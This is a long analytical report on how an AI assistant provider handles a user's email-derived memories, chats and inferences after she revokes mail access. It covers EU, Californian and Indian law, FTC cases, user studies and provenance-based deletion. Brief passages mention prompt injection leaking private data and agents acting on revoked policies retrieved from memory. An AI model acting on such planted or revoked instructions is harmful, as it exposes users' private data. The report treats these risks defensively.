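The law is least settled where C1 has reached a training set. Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB when a trained model counts as anonymous and what follows if its developer processed personal data unlawfully. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, directly or by asking it questions, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

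A few months earlier, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner had taken a different view, arguing that large language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a model's inputs and outputs. On that view, Maya might only be able to ask for C1 to be deleted from the training set and for certain answers to be blocked. The EDPB's approach allows that the model itself may contain her data.

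The opinion considers developers who trained a model unlawfully. A&O Shearman explains that if the developer later makes the model truly anonymous, the original breach shouldn't affect the model's later use. If the developer doesn't, regulators can impose fines or order erasure, and the EDPB accepted that in serious cases they might order the erasure of the whole model. Maya's case is different if the provider trained on C1 lawfully before she disconnected, because under Article 7(3) that training remains lawful. But if the model still contains her appointment, the provider is storing it and needs a continuing legal basis to do so. The reasoning behind Article 17 then applies to the model, although the opinion didn't analyze cases where training was lawful and consent was later withdrawn.

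The opinion also doesn't cover health data, as A&O Shearman points out, so the question most relevant to Maya remains open. A regulator choosing a remedy would consider whether the provider can technically remove one appointment from a model, but difficulty alone isn't a legal basis for keeping the data.

The same uncertainty affects the chats that OpenAI exempts from deletion because it has de-identified them. Removing Maya's name doesn't necessarily make C1 anonymous. According to Europrivacy's summary, the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation treat data as safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other records or infer something about the person from it. Data that fails any of these three tests needs further analysis. A chat about a particular clinic on a particular Tuesday could easily be linked to other records. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October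 2026.

### What the Digital Omnibus might change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information wasn't necessarily personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. Maya could then have been unable to exercise her data-protection rights over many de-identified chats. The member states rejected the change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, as of 22 October, the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations could begin. The GDPR's existing rules therefore still apply.

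A second amendment, which could matter more, would add an article allowing companies to rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data for AI. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that member states explicitly opposed it, but by October they had approved a version. The privacy campaign group noyb read the text as making almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful. Its article *AI* (2026) quotes founder Max Schrems calling this a "digital expropriation".

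That reading comes from a committed opponent of the proposal, and a court might interpret the article more narrowly. But even a moderate version would change Maya's legal position. A provider could rely on legitimate interests from the start, so she would have no consent to withdraw when she disconnected her mail. She would instead have to use her right to object, which noyb acknowledges the text preserves. The change might not solve the problem with health data, though White reports that the Council's position also includes new safeguards under which companies could use sensitive data to train AI.

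### California and India

If Maya lived in California, disconnecting her mail would have no legal effect on stored copies. She could request deletion under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and the business would have 45 days to respond, which it could extend by another 45. The business must also tell its service providers to delete the data. State regulations let it delay deleting backup copies until it restores or next uses the backup.

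It is harder to say what her request would cover. The right to delete applies to personal information that a business collected "from the consumer". The right to know is broader. The Act's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone, and in 2022 California's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose such inferences on request, even if it generated them internally. Maya could therefore probably make the provider disclose I1, but the provider could argue that it need not delete I1 because it generated the inference itself rather than collecting it from her. She might then learn that the assistant has recorded her as a fertility patient and have no clear right to make the provider delete the record.

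The argument could extend to E1, the email that the clinic wrote and Google delivered. It is weaker there because the Act's definition of collecting includes obtaining or accessing information "by any means", and the provider could reach the email only through Maya's account. California is also more explicit than Europe about trained models. Since January 2025, the Act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. A provider can therefore no longer argue that models, by their nature, cannot contain personal information, though whether a particular model contains Maya's appointment is still an open question.

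India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 links withdrawal to deletion most directly. A company must make it about as easy to withdraw consent as to give it. Once someone withdraws, the company must stop processing the data within a reasonable time, erase it, and make its contractors do the same, unless the law requires or permits the processing to continue. The Act has no general rule allowing a company to process data without consent because a contract requires it, and its list of "legitimate uses" is much narrower than Europe's legitimate interests. A provider in India would therefore find it harder to argue that it had never needed Maya's consent.

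Maya would still have to wait until May 2027, when the main duties take effect under the rules that the government published in November 2025. The rules also require companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year so that the authorities can obtain them for certain purposes. It is unclear how this fits with the requirement to erase data when consent is withdrawn. The most sensible reading is that a provider could retain Maya's data for the authorities but couldn't let the assistant go on using it.

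### Promises to delete

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Two of its cases closely resemble Maya's situation.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and told users that it would delete their photos and videos if they deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that, until at least October 2019, the company kept them indefinitely. It also alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had used some of their photos to develop the technology. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. The company also had to delete material it had made from users' images, including facial-feature data extracted without proper consent and face-recognition models.

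The FTC and the Department of Justice alleged in 2023 that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's Alexa voice recordings, it failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases. Amazon disputed the claims but agreed to pay $25 million, and the settlement barred it from improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. A user would have a very similar complaint against a company that deleted their email but kept an answer quoting it.

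Both cases settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right. Part of the Alexa case also rested on a law protecting children. The cases are strongest as a warning against inaccurate promises, which is why Mistral's broad claim that there is "no data to delete" is risky. A provider that openly said it would keep C1 would be harder to accuse of deception, though the FTC could still argue that keeping it was unfair.

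### Court orders and Google's terms

A court order can prevent a provider from deleting a record. In May 2025, in a copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers had brought against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even when a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the logs it had already saved under the order remained in storage.

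The order targeted the model's answers, so it would have covered C1. If Maya had deleted the chat that summer, it would have disappeared from her history, but OpenAI would have kept a copy. However, the order required OpenAI to keep the preserved data separate, and preserving evidence doesn't require an assistant to keep using it in conversation. A provider under a legal hold can therefore stop using a record, tell the user why it hasn't deleted it, and delete it when the hold ends.

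European law makes it harder to follow American orders to keep deleted chats. The exception in Article 17(3) for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or national law, so an American order doesn't qualify by itself. The exception for legal claims might apply, because a company needs evidence to defend a lawsuit. But it covers only data necessary for the claim, and millions of people's deleted chats may be more than one copyright dispute requires.

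Google's terms for outside developers are stricter than the law in some respects. Gmail's contents are among the most restricted data an outside app can request. Google's user data policy allows the app to use them only to provide or improve features that are prominent to the user, and it applies the same limits to anything the developer derives from them. A separate rule for Google's workplace services, including Gmail, bars developers from using the data to train general AI models.

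These terms probably explain OpenAI's promise about training on Google data, but its exception for ChatGPT's responses seems hard to reconcile with them. If Maya's mail is in Gmail, the quotation in C1 is hard to describe as anything but derived data. Using M1 to personalise unrelated conversations after Maya disconnects also seems hard to justify as part of a mail feature she has switched off.

Google's user data policy has no general deadline for deleting data after a user revokes access. Google could add one, since its rules for YouTube developers already require deletion after revocation. Only Google can enforce the policy. Maya can report a breach but can't sue over it, and the policy doesn't protect her from Gemini, which belongs to Google.

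### Other people in the mailbox

Maya's mailbox also contains other people's personal data. The clinic's email may name a doctor, and another message may describe a friend's illness. The GDPR exempts Maya when she keeps such messages for purely personal reasons, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that processes them for her. Maya also can't consent on her friend's behalf.

A provider would most likely rely on legitimate interests for these people, since it can hardly help Maya with her mail without reading what others write to her. The EDPB took this approach to bank-account apps in its payment guidelines, which call the people on the other side of a transaction "silent parties". It accepted that an app could process their data to serve its customer, but generally not for other purposes. If the same applies to mail, the justification for keeping the friend's data weakens greatly once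 Maya disconnects, even if she is happy for the assistant to remember everything.

The friend's illness is a harder case because legitimate interests can't justify processing health data. She never gave explicit consent, and she probably doesn't know that the assistant exists. On a strict reading, a mail assistant breaks the law whenever it reads a message like hers, though regulators have so far shown little willingness to adopt that reading. The AEPD warns that an agent's logs and memory can hold data about people who were never meant to be part of the processing, and suggests keeping memory for different tasks and users separate. It doesn't explain how someone in the friend's position would find out that an assistant holds her data.

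If she finds out, she has the same rights of access and erasure as Maya. But a provider that organises memory by user account may have no easy way to find information about her, and searching every user's stored memories for her name would create another privacy problem.

### Maya's records under consent and under contract

The table shows how EU law applies to each item on the list. The first column of outcomes applies if the provider relied on Maya's consent for everything it did with her mail. The second applies if it relied on contract, with explicit consent only for health data, and Maya withdrew that consent when she disconnected.

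| Item | Consent | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| E1, the provider's copy of the clinic's email | Erase | Erase, because the mail feature no longer needs it |
| C1, the answer quoting the appointment | Erase, unless a separate basis for chat history was in place from the start | Chat history can stay in general, but this answer contains health data |
| M1, the saved memory of clinic visits | Erase | Probably erase; it was hardly necessary, and it concerns health |
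| S1, the line about Tuesday mornings | Remove whatever depends on M1 | Can probably stay |
| I1, the inference about fertility treatment | Erase | Erase |
| D1, the letter to her employer | Can probably stay, because Maya asked for it | Can probably stay |
| T1, the daily task | Stop it from reading mail | Stop it from reading mail |
| U1, the message Maya typed | Not affected | Not affected |

The provider should delete E1, M1 and I1 whichever legal basis it relies on, because they concern Maya's health and the assistant no longer needs them to read her mail. The case for deleting I1 is the clearest, since the provider would struggle to show that guessing about fertility treatment was ever necessary for a contract or that Maya had explicitly agreed to it.

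The table would look different outside Europe. A Californian provider could keep all eight items until Maya asked for deletion, and could then resist her request to delete I1. In India, once the Act's main duties apply, the result should be close to the consent column, except for the year of compulsory retention.

C1 is the most difficult item under EU law. A duty to erase it follows fairly directly from the rules on health data, but erasing it would also remove part of a conversation that Maya may want to keep. D1 raises a milder form of the same problem if the letter mentions the clinic. Maya's request to write and save the letter is good evidence that she wanted the provider to store it, but a regulator might not accept the request as explicit consent. Maya can keep the copy on her own computer, and the provider has no duty to erase it.

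When Maya disconnects, the provider can ask whether she wants to keep the answer and the letter, and explain that both may contain information about her health. If she says yes, the provider has new explicit consent for those two records, and she can withdraw that consent later.

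## Deciding what the withdrawal covers

When Maya clicks "disconnect", she tells the provider to stop reading her mail, but not what to do with M1, C1 and the other records it already holds. She may not know those records exist. Where the law doesn't settle the matter, the provider has to work out what she probably meant.

People often disconnect apps for ordinary reasons, such as no longer using them. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 Google users and then asked 214 of them to review the apps that had access to their accounts. Afterwards, 76 wanted to remove at least one app, and 41 mentioned apps they no longer used. Some had assumed that deleting an app from their phone had already ended its access. The survey didn't cover data the apps had already copied, so it doesn't show what people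 expect to happen to that data when they disconnect an app.

Users' beliefs about AI memory don't settle this either, because they vary widely. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China. Some thought an assistant's memory lasted only for one conversation. Others thought their chats were used to train the model, or that the model picked out important points and stored them separately, and several had no idea. Someone who believes memory ends with the conversation will think there is nothing left to delete, while someone who believes it is part of the training may think deletion is hopeless.

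The provider could interpret Maya's click as ending access only, as also ending the use of what it has already learned, or as requiring deletion too.

### Ending access only

Maya's chats belong to her, and she may have spent a month planning around what is in them. Someone who cancels a newspaper subscription doesn't expect the publisher to take back the old copies. Maya might also be disconnecting just to fix a fault, the only reason Anthropic's help page gives for disconnecting, and expect everything to be there when she reconnects a minute later.

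Losing an assistant's memory can hurt users. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) examined posts from a Reddit community for Replika and classed 866 of them as complaints about lost continuity, the smallest category of complaint but arguably the most painful per incident. The word "Reset" appeared 315 times. Maya would probably mind less, because Replika's users often treat it as a partner and they lost its memories through faults, not by choice.

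A closer comparison is *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 12 disabled adults in the United States. Seven welcomed an assistant remembering information about their disability or body between conversations. "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see," one said. The researchers consider memory an accessibility feature for people who type slowly or are tired of explaining themselves. If an assistant had learned such a fact from an email, deleting it when the user disconnected their email account would harm the user, who might not realise why the assistant had become less helpful.

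This is a good argument for leaving C1 and D1 alone, since Maya asked for both. It is much weaker for M1 and I1, which the assistant wrote without being asked. If the history is hers, she should also decide whether the assistant keeps using it.

### Ending use as well

Maya let the assistant read her mail so that it could help her with it, and that purpose is now over. The best-developed account of why this matters is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting it came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

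Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the conditions under which it moves (the "transmission principle"). Nobody can judge whether a flow respects the norms of its setting without specifying all five. She rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy or sharing as little as possible.

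In E1, a clinic sends Maya details of her appointment in confidence. When she asks about her week and the assistant fetches the email, the assistant becomes a new recipient, but it is using the information to answer her request. M1 allows the same fact to enter any later conversation, including one about a job application. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls this "contextual migration" and argues that it can violate privacy even if the user gave the information voluntarily and opted in to memory. Once Maya disconnects, her request for help with her mail no longer justifies using M1.

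Taheri and colleagues give examples of how irritating such migration can be. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepared things in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. When the same person asked where to go for dinner with a friend, the assistant said the idea didn't fit their diet, which they had discussed in a separate part of the assistant. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees also wanted to limit what an assistant could use its memories for.

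Current systems make such limits hard to apply. Ding and colleagues found that consent mostly exists in the interface and isn't attached to the stored record. M1 may therefore look the same before and after Maya disconnects, even though the permission behind it has gone.

Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that courts applying contextual integrity would tend to favour companies, because the theory's results are uncertain and companies can afford better arguments. To apply the theory to a new technology, an analyst first looks for a similar older setting and then asks whether any departure from its norms serves worthwhile purposes. The result depends mostly on which setting the analyst chooses. A provider could compare its assistant to a secretary, who would naturally remember the clinic after losing access to the inbox, while Maya could compare it to an accountant, who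 should return her papers when the job ends.

Diamantis is writing about judges, but a product team choosing its own default has the same freedom, which is a good reason to fix the default for each kind of record in advance. But even the secretary comparison doesn't help the provider much, since a discreet secretary wouldn't mention the clinic while helping Maya write to her boss.

### Requiring deletion

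A breach could expose an unused record, and a software fault could bring it back into use. Ohrimenko adds that keeping traces of deleted information is riskier when an assistant can operate other tools, because an attacker can plant text that tricks the assistant into sending private information elsewhere.

Some people also object to the record existing at all. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 American users who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. Some feared that the assistant would use the information again. Others disliked that it was still stored, and one described it as a persistent "digital file". The researchers recruited only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so the survey can't show how common these feelings are.

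Many users don't expect deletion to work. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) covers women seeking sexual and reproductive health information, a situation close to Maya's. Most participants (15) believed the company would probably keep copies of their data even after they deleted it. In *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026), users similarly felt that what they had shared with romantic chatbots stayed active after they tried to end the relationship. A provider shouldn't treat these expectations as permission, because people can expect a company to keep their data and still object to it.

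Taheri and colleagues offer an explanation for why ending use satisfies some people and not others. Their participants were in effect disclosing to two recipients, the assistant and the company behind it. Ending use could satisfy those who thought mainly of the assistant, which they saw as a discreet helper that needed the facts. It could not satisfy those who thought of the company, because they wanted limits on how long the company kept the facts.

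Whether a tool stores data can greatly affect what people will share with it. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents preferred an AI to a human for reading sensitive documents, provided the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents preferred the AI if a technology company would receive the images. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice-based memory assistant, reports that 92% of survey participants were concerned about a system keeping their conversations, but 64% would accept a listening assistant that asked for consent. Its designers concluded that deletion had to be real, because users had accepted the system believing they controlled the record. These answers concern hypothetical products, but they suggest that some people will connect their mail only if they believe they can withdraw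 it later.

*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found four apps in which withdrawing consent to the privacy policy also cleared personal information and details of connected devices, with a separate option to delete the whole account.

The main objection to deletion is that it can't be undone, and Maya may have disconnected by mistake or just stopped using the feature. It is therefore best to stop using the information first and delete it soon afterwards. Maya has to repeat herself if the provider wrongly stops using M1, but the clinic may come up in front of a colleague if the provider wrongly keeps using it. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants kept separate assistants for work and personal life for much the same reason, and found that "untangling the overlap is harder than instructing them on something new."

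### Facts that should change the default

The assistant should remove sensitive records sooner. Xu and colleagues sorted their incidents into 15 categories, including health and reproductive information and less obvious ones such as negative self-image and tense relationships with colleagues. Context also mattered within a category. A user might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology but not that they are looking for another job. Even a rule covering only health information would affect many people, since Dash and colleagues found such information in the saved memories of 35% of their participants.

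The provider should judge sensitivity from the record, not from the user's decision to disconnect. Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2020), in *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy*, surveyed 191 people in the United States and Europe about deleting social media posts. Of those who had deleted any, 64% had done so because a post was no longer relevant and only 5% because it concerned health. Yet 51% of all participants agreed that deleting a post indicates that it was sensitive, damaging or embarrassing. Disconnecting is therefore weak evidence that Maya has something to hide, but other people may treat it as strong evidence, so the assistant shouldn't draw attention to it.

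If the user gives a reason for revoking access, it should usually override the default. Ohrimenko lists four reasons for wanting information gone: the user regrets putting it on record, it is out of date, they don't want it to affect future replies, or they fear a leak. Regret and fear of a leak call for deletion. A user who only wants different replies needs the assistant to stop using the information, and outdated information may just need correcting. If Maya explains that she is moving to another mail service, the provider can reasonably offer to keep more of her information.

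The assistant can normally keep a fact Maya typed herself, because she gave it to the assistant separately. But the provider has to check whether she only confirmed something the assistant got from her mail. If the assistant asked whether her clinic visit was still on Tuesday and she answered "yes", that exchange should count as derived from E1.

The assistant should delete information about other people by default. Maya's friend, whose illness appears in another email, can't disconnect the assistant herself. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent should govern when an assistant's actions affect people who never used it. The smart home study found that no app let bystanders delete their own data, which left them dependent on the account holder. Maya can keep her friend's email in her mailbox, but if she chooses to keep what the assistant learned, that choice shouldn't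 cover saved memories about her friend. The assistant could also mistake the friend's diagnosis for Maya's. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants did research for clients, and the assistant began recording the clients' details as the participant's own.

If Maya's employer disconnected the account, the provider can't infer from that what she wants. The employer is making a decision about its own mail, so the provider should stop using what came from that mail and follow the employer's retention rules. It shouldn't offer to let Maya keep any of it. Ding and colleagues suggest testing whether an administrator can narrow an assistant's authority "without silently orphaning old state", meaning without leaving behind records that no current rule covers.

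Permanent deletion matters more for some records than for others. If the provider deletes its copy of E1, Maya can reconnect and the assistant can fetch the email again. C1 and D1 deserve more caution than the other records, because the assistant can't recreate C1 exactly and D1 may include edits Maya made by hand.

### A default for each of Maya's records

The table assumes that Maya disconnected her own personal account and gave no reason. Some laws require the provider to delete more than this.

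| Item | Default | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| E1, the provider's copy of the clinic's email | Delete at once | If Maya has since deleted the original, this is the last copy |
| C1, the answer quoting the appointment | Leave it in her history, keep it out of other conversations, and ask her | It contains health information, and she may not know the chat exists |
| M1, the saved memory of clinic visits | Stop using it at once and delete it after a week | She may rely on the assistant to keep Tuesdays free |
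| S1, the line about Tuesday mornings | Rewrite it from U1 alone | It may look the same as before, so she may think nothing has changed |
| I1, the inference about fertility treatment | Delete at once, with no offer to keep it | She may never learn that the assistant made the guess |
| D1, the letter to her employer | Keep the file, form no memories from it, and ask her | It may reveal as much as the email did |
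| T1, the daily task | Stop it, and ask before restarting it if she reconnects | Someone fixing a fault loses a routine they wanted |
| U1, the message Maya typed | Keep it and go on using it | She may have typed it only because of the appointments |

Keeping M1 for a week is a compromise. Xu and colleagues built a prototype, FENCE, that keeps conversations on sensitive subjects out of an assistant's memory and deletes them after 24 hours. Users can extend that period to three days or a week. A day is too short for someone who disconnects on a Friday and notices the effect on Monday. A month would catch more mistakes but expose M1 to a breach for longer.

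The objection to deleting I1 at once is serious, because Maya might want to know that the assistant had guessed at fertility treatment, especially if the guess had affected its earlier replies. But storing the guess for another week in case she looks for it exposes her to the risk she would probably most want to avoid. Before she confirms the disconnection, the assistant should instead show her what it has saved from her mail, behind a link she can open in private.

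C1 stays out of other conversations, but if Maya reopens that chat and asks a follow-up question, the assistant can read the answer again. She has chosen to return to it, and it would be odd for the assistant not to recognise its own words. The assistant still shouldn't use the answer to create a new version of M1.

Stopping T1 may take more than switching off the schedule. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that when an assistant has passed part of a job to another AI agent, that agent may carry on as though the user still consented. If T1 had sent a request to a travel agent's software to rebook Maya's train around the appointment, the provider would need to cancel that request too.

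U1 is the easiest to justify keeping. Maya typed it herself, so she would be surprised if disconnecting her mail deleted it. She can remove it if the appointments were her only reason for mentioning it.

### What to ask, and when

When Maya disconnects, the provider could avoid much of this guesswork by asking her. Only she knows her reasons, and in Europe a clear yes may be what allows the provider to keep C1 and D1.

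But *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) argues that people can't understand every relevant fact at the moment a company asks them to choose. To answer a full set of questions, Maya would need to know how a saved memory differs from a line in a summary, and what the assistant might infer from either. She has just clicked a button to get rid of something and probably wants to leave the page.

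Taheri and colleagues discussed a similar control with eight of their participants. It would have let them choose, for each message, whether the assistant should remember it. Four didn't want it. One couldn't predict when a fact would be relevant, and another rarely noticed what the assistant saved, so wouldn't use the control. Asking users when they disconnect an account would burden them less, since people disconnect accounts far less often than they send messages. All five participants who discussed seeing what the assistant had stored, or where its information came from, liked the idea.

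Alternatively, the assistant can apply a protective default and let the user relax it. FENCE does this by protecting all 15 of its categories at first. Xu and colleagues had 15 people try both FENCE and ordinary memory controls. Participants found FENCE more usable and trustworthy, and they better understood what it would remember. They liked setting one rule in advance instead of managing each disclosure. However, the sessions lasted about an hour and used fictional scenarios, and the researchers were testing their own design. FENCE also acts before an assistant saves anything, whereas Maya's records already exist, so the trial supports protective defaults in general more than any particular default after disconnection.

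A reversible default helps only people who come back to change it. In Balash and colleagues' survey, 80% of participants with connected apps rarely or never reviewed them, so for most people, whatever the provider does when they disconnect will be final.

The best design combines the two approaches. The provider applies the default to the notes the assistant made for its own use, such as M1 and I1, and asks only about C1 and D1, which it wrote for Maya. She can recognise a chat or a letter, and she is more likely to miss one. After she confirms the disconnection, she could see this:

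> You've disconnected your mail. The assistant has stopped using its notes from your mail and will delete them within 7 days. You can undo this until then.
>
> Some of your chats and files may contain details from your mail, including health information. Do you want to keep them?
>
> Keep them / Delete them / Let me choose

The undo option would restore M1 but not I1, which the provider has already deleted. "Let me choose" would open a list of the affected chats and files.

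The notice doesn't mention the clinic, because someone else may be able to see the screen. Every user should get the same wording, including the reference to health. If that reference appeared only when the assistant had found health information, anyone who read the notice could tell that it had.

The notice also separates disconnecting from deleting and gives a time limit for the notes. One of the smart home apps described both "Revoke Consent" and "Delete Account" as erasing personal data, so users couldn't easily tell which they needed. *ExD* (2023) cites earlier research in which people assumed that data was deleted once they could no longer see it. If the notice said only that the assistant had "forgotten" Maya's mail, she might think the notes were already gone.

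If Maya closes the notice without answering, the provider should send one neutral reminder before the week ends. This is unlikely to annoy many people, since 95% of Balash and colleagues' participants wanted a reminder at least once a year to review which apps could open their accounts. If she still doesn't answer, D1 can stay in her files and C1 in her history, but the assistant should not use either in other conversations. In Europe, though, silence isn't explicit consent, so the provider should remove the appointment from C1.

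## Removing stored copies and the records derived from them

After Maya confirms the disconnection, the provider has to carry out its decisions about E1 and the five records derived from it. The work has five steps:

1. Block retrieval, so that E1 and anything derived from it can't enter the context of another conversation.
2. Find the derived records by following their provenance, the record of which items the assistant used to produce which others.
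3. Delete each derived record, or rebuild it from sources that Maya hasn't withdrawn.
4. Clear the search indexes and caches, which hold the same information in other forms.
5. Let old backups expire, and repeat the deletion if anyone restores one before then.

Blocking comes first because the later steps take time. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withdraws every affected record before repairing any of them, and restores a repaired record only after it passes a set of checks. Without the initial withdrawal, repairs took about half as long, but every affected record stayed available in the meantime. If Maya asked about her week then, the assistant could mention the clinic and save a new memory of it. The provider won't know which records to block until it has traced them, so it should briefly pause all of Maya's memory while it does so, then block only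 the affected records.

The disconnect button should start this process directly, rather than send the model a message asking it to forget Maya's mail. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark of plain-language requests to forget, shows why such messages are unreliable. In some memory systems, a request could overwrite a stored note but not delete it. Another system updated and merged its memories offline, too late for the request to take effect.

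### Why a mark is not enough

The quickest way to block a record is soft revocation, also called soft deletion, which marks the record invalid but keeps it. Many memory systems already work this way because developers want a history they can audit. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Kumiho, which keeps every version of a memory permanently and leaves outdated ones out of ordinary searches. The mark helps only if the software checks it each time it fetches a record.

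In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether five memory systems make that check. They loaded each system with a revoked workplace policy and its replacement, then asked an agent to make a decision. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one didn't. They used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

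Two of the systems returned the revoked policy to the agent. Graphiti did so by default, and mem0 did so only after the researchers switched off a default filter. Both ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario, which the researchers attributed to the revoked policy's more absolute wording. The agent received the text of both policies without the mark, so it had no reliable way to tell which was in force. The table combines both systems' results, with 1,620 trials in each row.

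| Protection | Trials in which the agent took the unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| A prompt telling the model to ignore superseded facts | 37.2% |
| A check on the action the agent chose | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes revoked records at retrieval | 0% |

The check on actions had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies. More capable models weren't consistently safer. The rate without protection ranged from 15% to 60% across the nine models, and both the lowest and highest rates came from the cheaper, faster group.

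The study tested revoked policies, not revoked user consent, so its 43.1% figure doesn't estimate how often an assistant would bring up Maya's clinic. A revoked policy has a replacement that contradicts it. M1 has no replacement, so if the software retrieved it, nothing else in the context would give the model a reason to ignore it. The provider should still apply the study's lesson and enforce the mark at retrieval rather than rely on an instruction to the model.

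Some memory products don't let developers filter out marked records. Zep, for example, marks records internally but doesn't pass the mark to the application. Shen and colleagues also tested whether the systems could detect a revocation from plain text that contradicted an earlier policy. Zep recorded the revocation in six of nine scenarios, Graphiti in four, and the other three systems in none. The provider's own software should therefore set the mark when Maya disconnects.

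A working filter stops the assistant from using a record but leaves the record in storage. It suits M1 during the week in which Maya can change her mind, after which the provider still has to delete the record.

### Tracing what came from the email

To find the derived records, the provider needs a rule for what counts as derived. Ohrimenko proposes one as part of DeLLM, a system that manages the exchange between a user and a model. Under this rule, a message taints every message the model writes while it is in the context. Taint also passes along a chain, so if the email was in the context when the model wrote an answer, and that answer was in the context when the model wrote a memory, the email taints the memory too.

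The dependence set of a message *m* contains *m* and everything it taints. Ohrimenko defines it recursively:

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m′*), for every *m′* that had *m* in its context

A deletion is complete when the history contains nothing from Dep(*m*) and still contains everything else.

The rule counts any answer as tainted if the email was in the context, even if the answer never mentions the clinic. DeLLM will therefore sometimes delete harmless text, but it will also catch I1.

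DeLLM stores these dependencies as a provenance graph. Each message is a point in the graph, and when the model writes a reply, DeLLM adds an arrow to the reply from every message in its context. To delete a message, DeLLM follows all the arrows leading out from it, and removes that message and every message it reaches. The graph takes up little space because Ohrimenko retrieves at most five past messages for each reply.

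Six arrows connect Maya's records: E1 to C1, E1 to I1, C1 to M1, C1 to D1, M1 to S1, and U1 to S1. The traversal below starts from the clinic's email.

| Record examined | Arrows lead to | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|
| E1, the clinic's email | C1, I1 | E1, C1, I1 |
| C1, the chat answer | M1, D1 | E1, C1, I1, M1, D1 |
| I1, the inference | Nothing | No change |
| M1, the saved memory | S1 | E1, C1, I1, M1, D1, S1 |
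| D1, the letter | Nothing | No change |
| S1, the summary line | Nothing | No change, so the traversal ends |

The traversal never reaches U1, the message Maya typed, because the arrow between them runs from U1 to S1. It also misses T1, the daily task, because the assistant didn't write it from the email, so the provider has to stop that task separately. Since Maya has withdrawn her whole mailbox, the provider repeats the traversal from every email the assistant fetched and combines the results.

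S1 is in the dependence set, but it also has a source that Maya hasn't withdrawn. Ohrimenko suggests treating a summary as a derived message and regenerating it from whatever sources survive. Without M1, only U1 is left, so the assistant can use it to write a new line stating that Maya is off on Tuesday mornings. The old S1 must stay out of the context while the assistant writes the new line, or that line will also be tainted.

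Applied strictly, closure would also delete C1 and D1, which Maya may want to keep. Ohrimenko points out that the same traversal can show a user what a deletion would remove before it happens. The provider can use this traversal to fill the list behind "Let me choose" in the disconnection notice, then delete records according to Maya's choices.

DeLLM would need two additions to handle Maya's case. It never draws an arrow to a user's message, so it would treat Maya's reply to a question about her clinic visit as an independent source. The provider could fix this by adding an arrow from the assistant's question to her answer. DeLLM also covers only conversations, and Ohrimenko leaves tools for future work, so the provider would have to add arrows from a fetched email and to a saved file.

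### How well DeLLM deletes

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano. One test used 100 invented people, each described in ten short statements. The other used facts about invented authors, with 40 to delete and 400 to keep. She asked each system to delete certain facts, then measured how often it could still answer questions about them.

| System | People, GPT-4.1 nano | People, GPT-5 nano | Authors, GPT-4.1 nano | Authors, GPT-5 nano |
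|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory at all | 1% | 1.7% | 32.5% | 35% |
| Ordinary memory, asked to forget | 96% | 98.5% | 70% | 95% |
| DeLLM | 2.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% | 37.5% |

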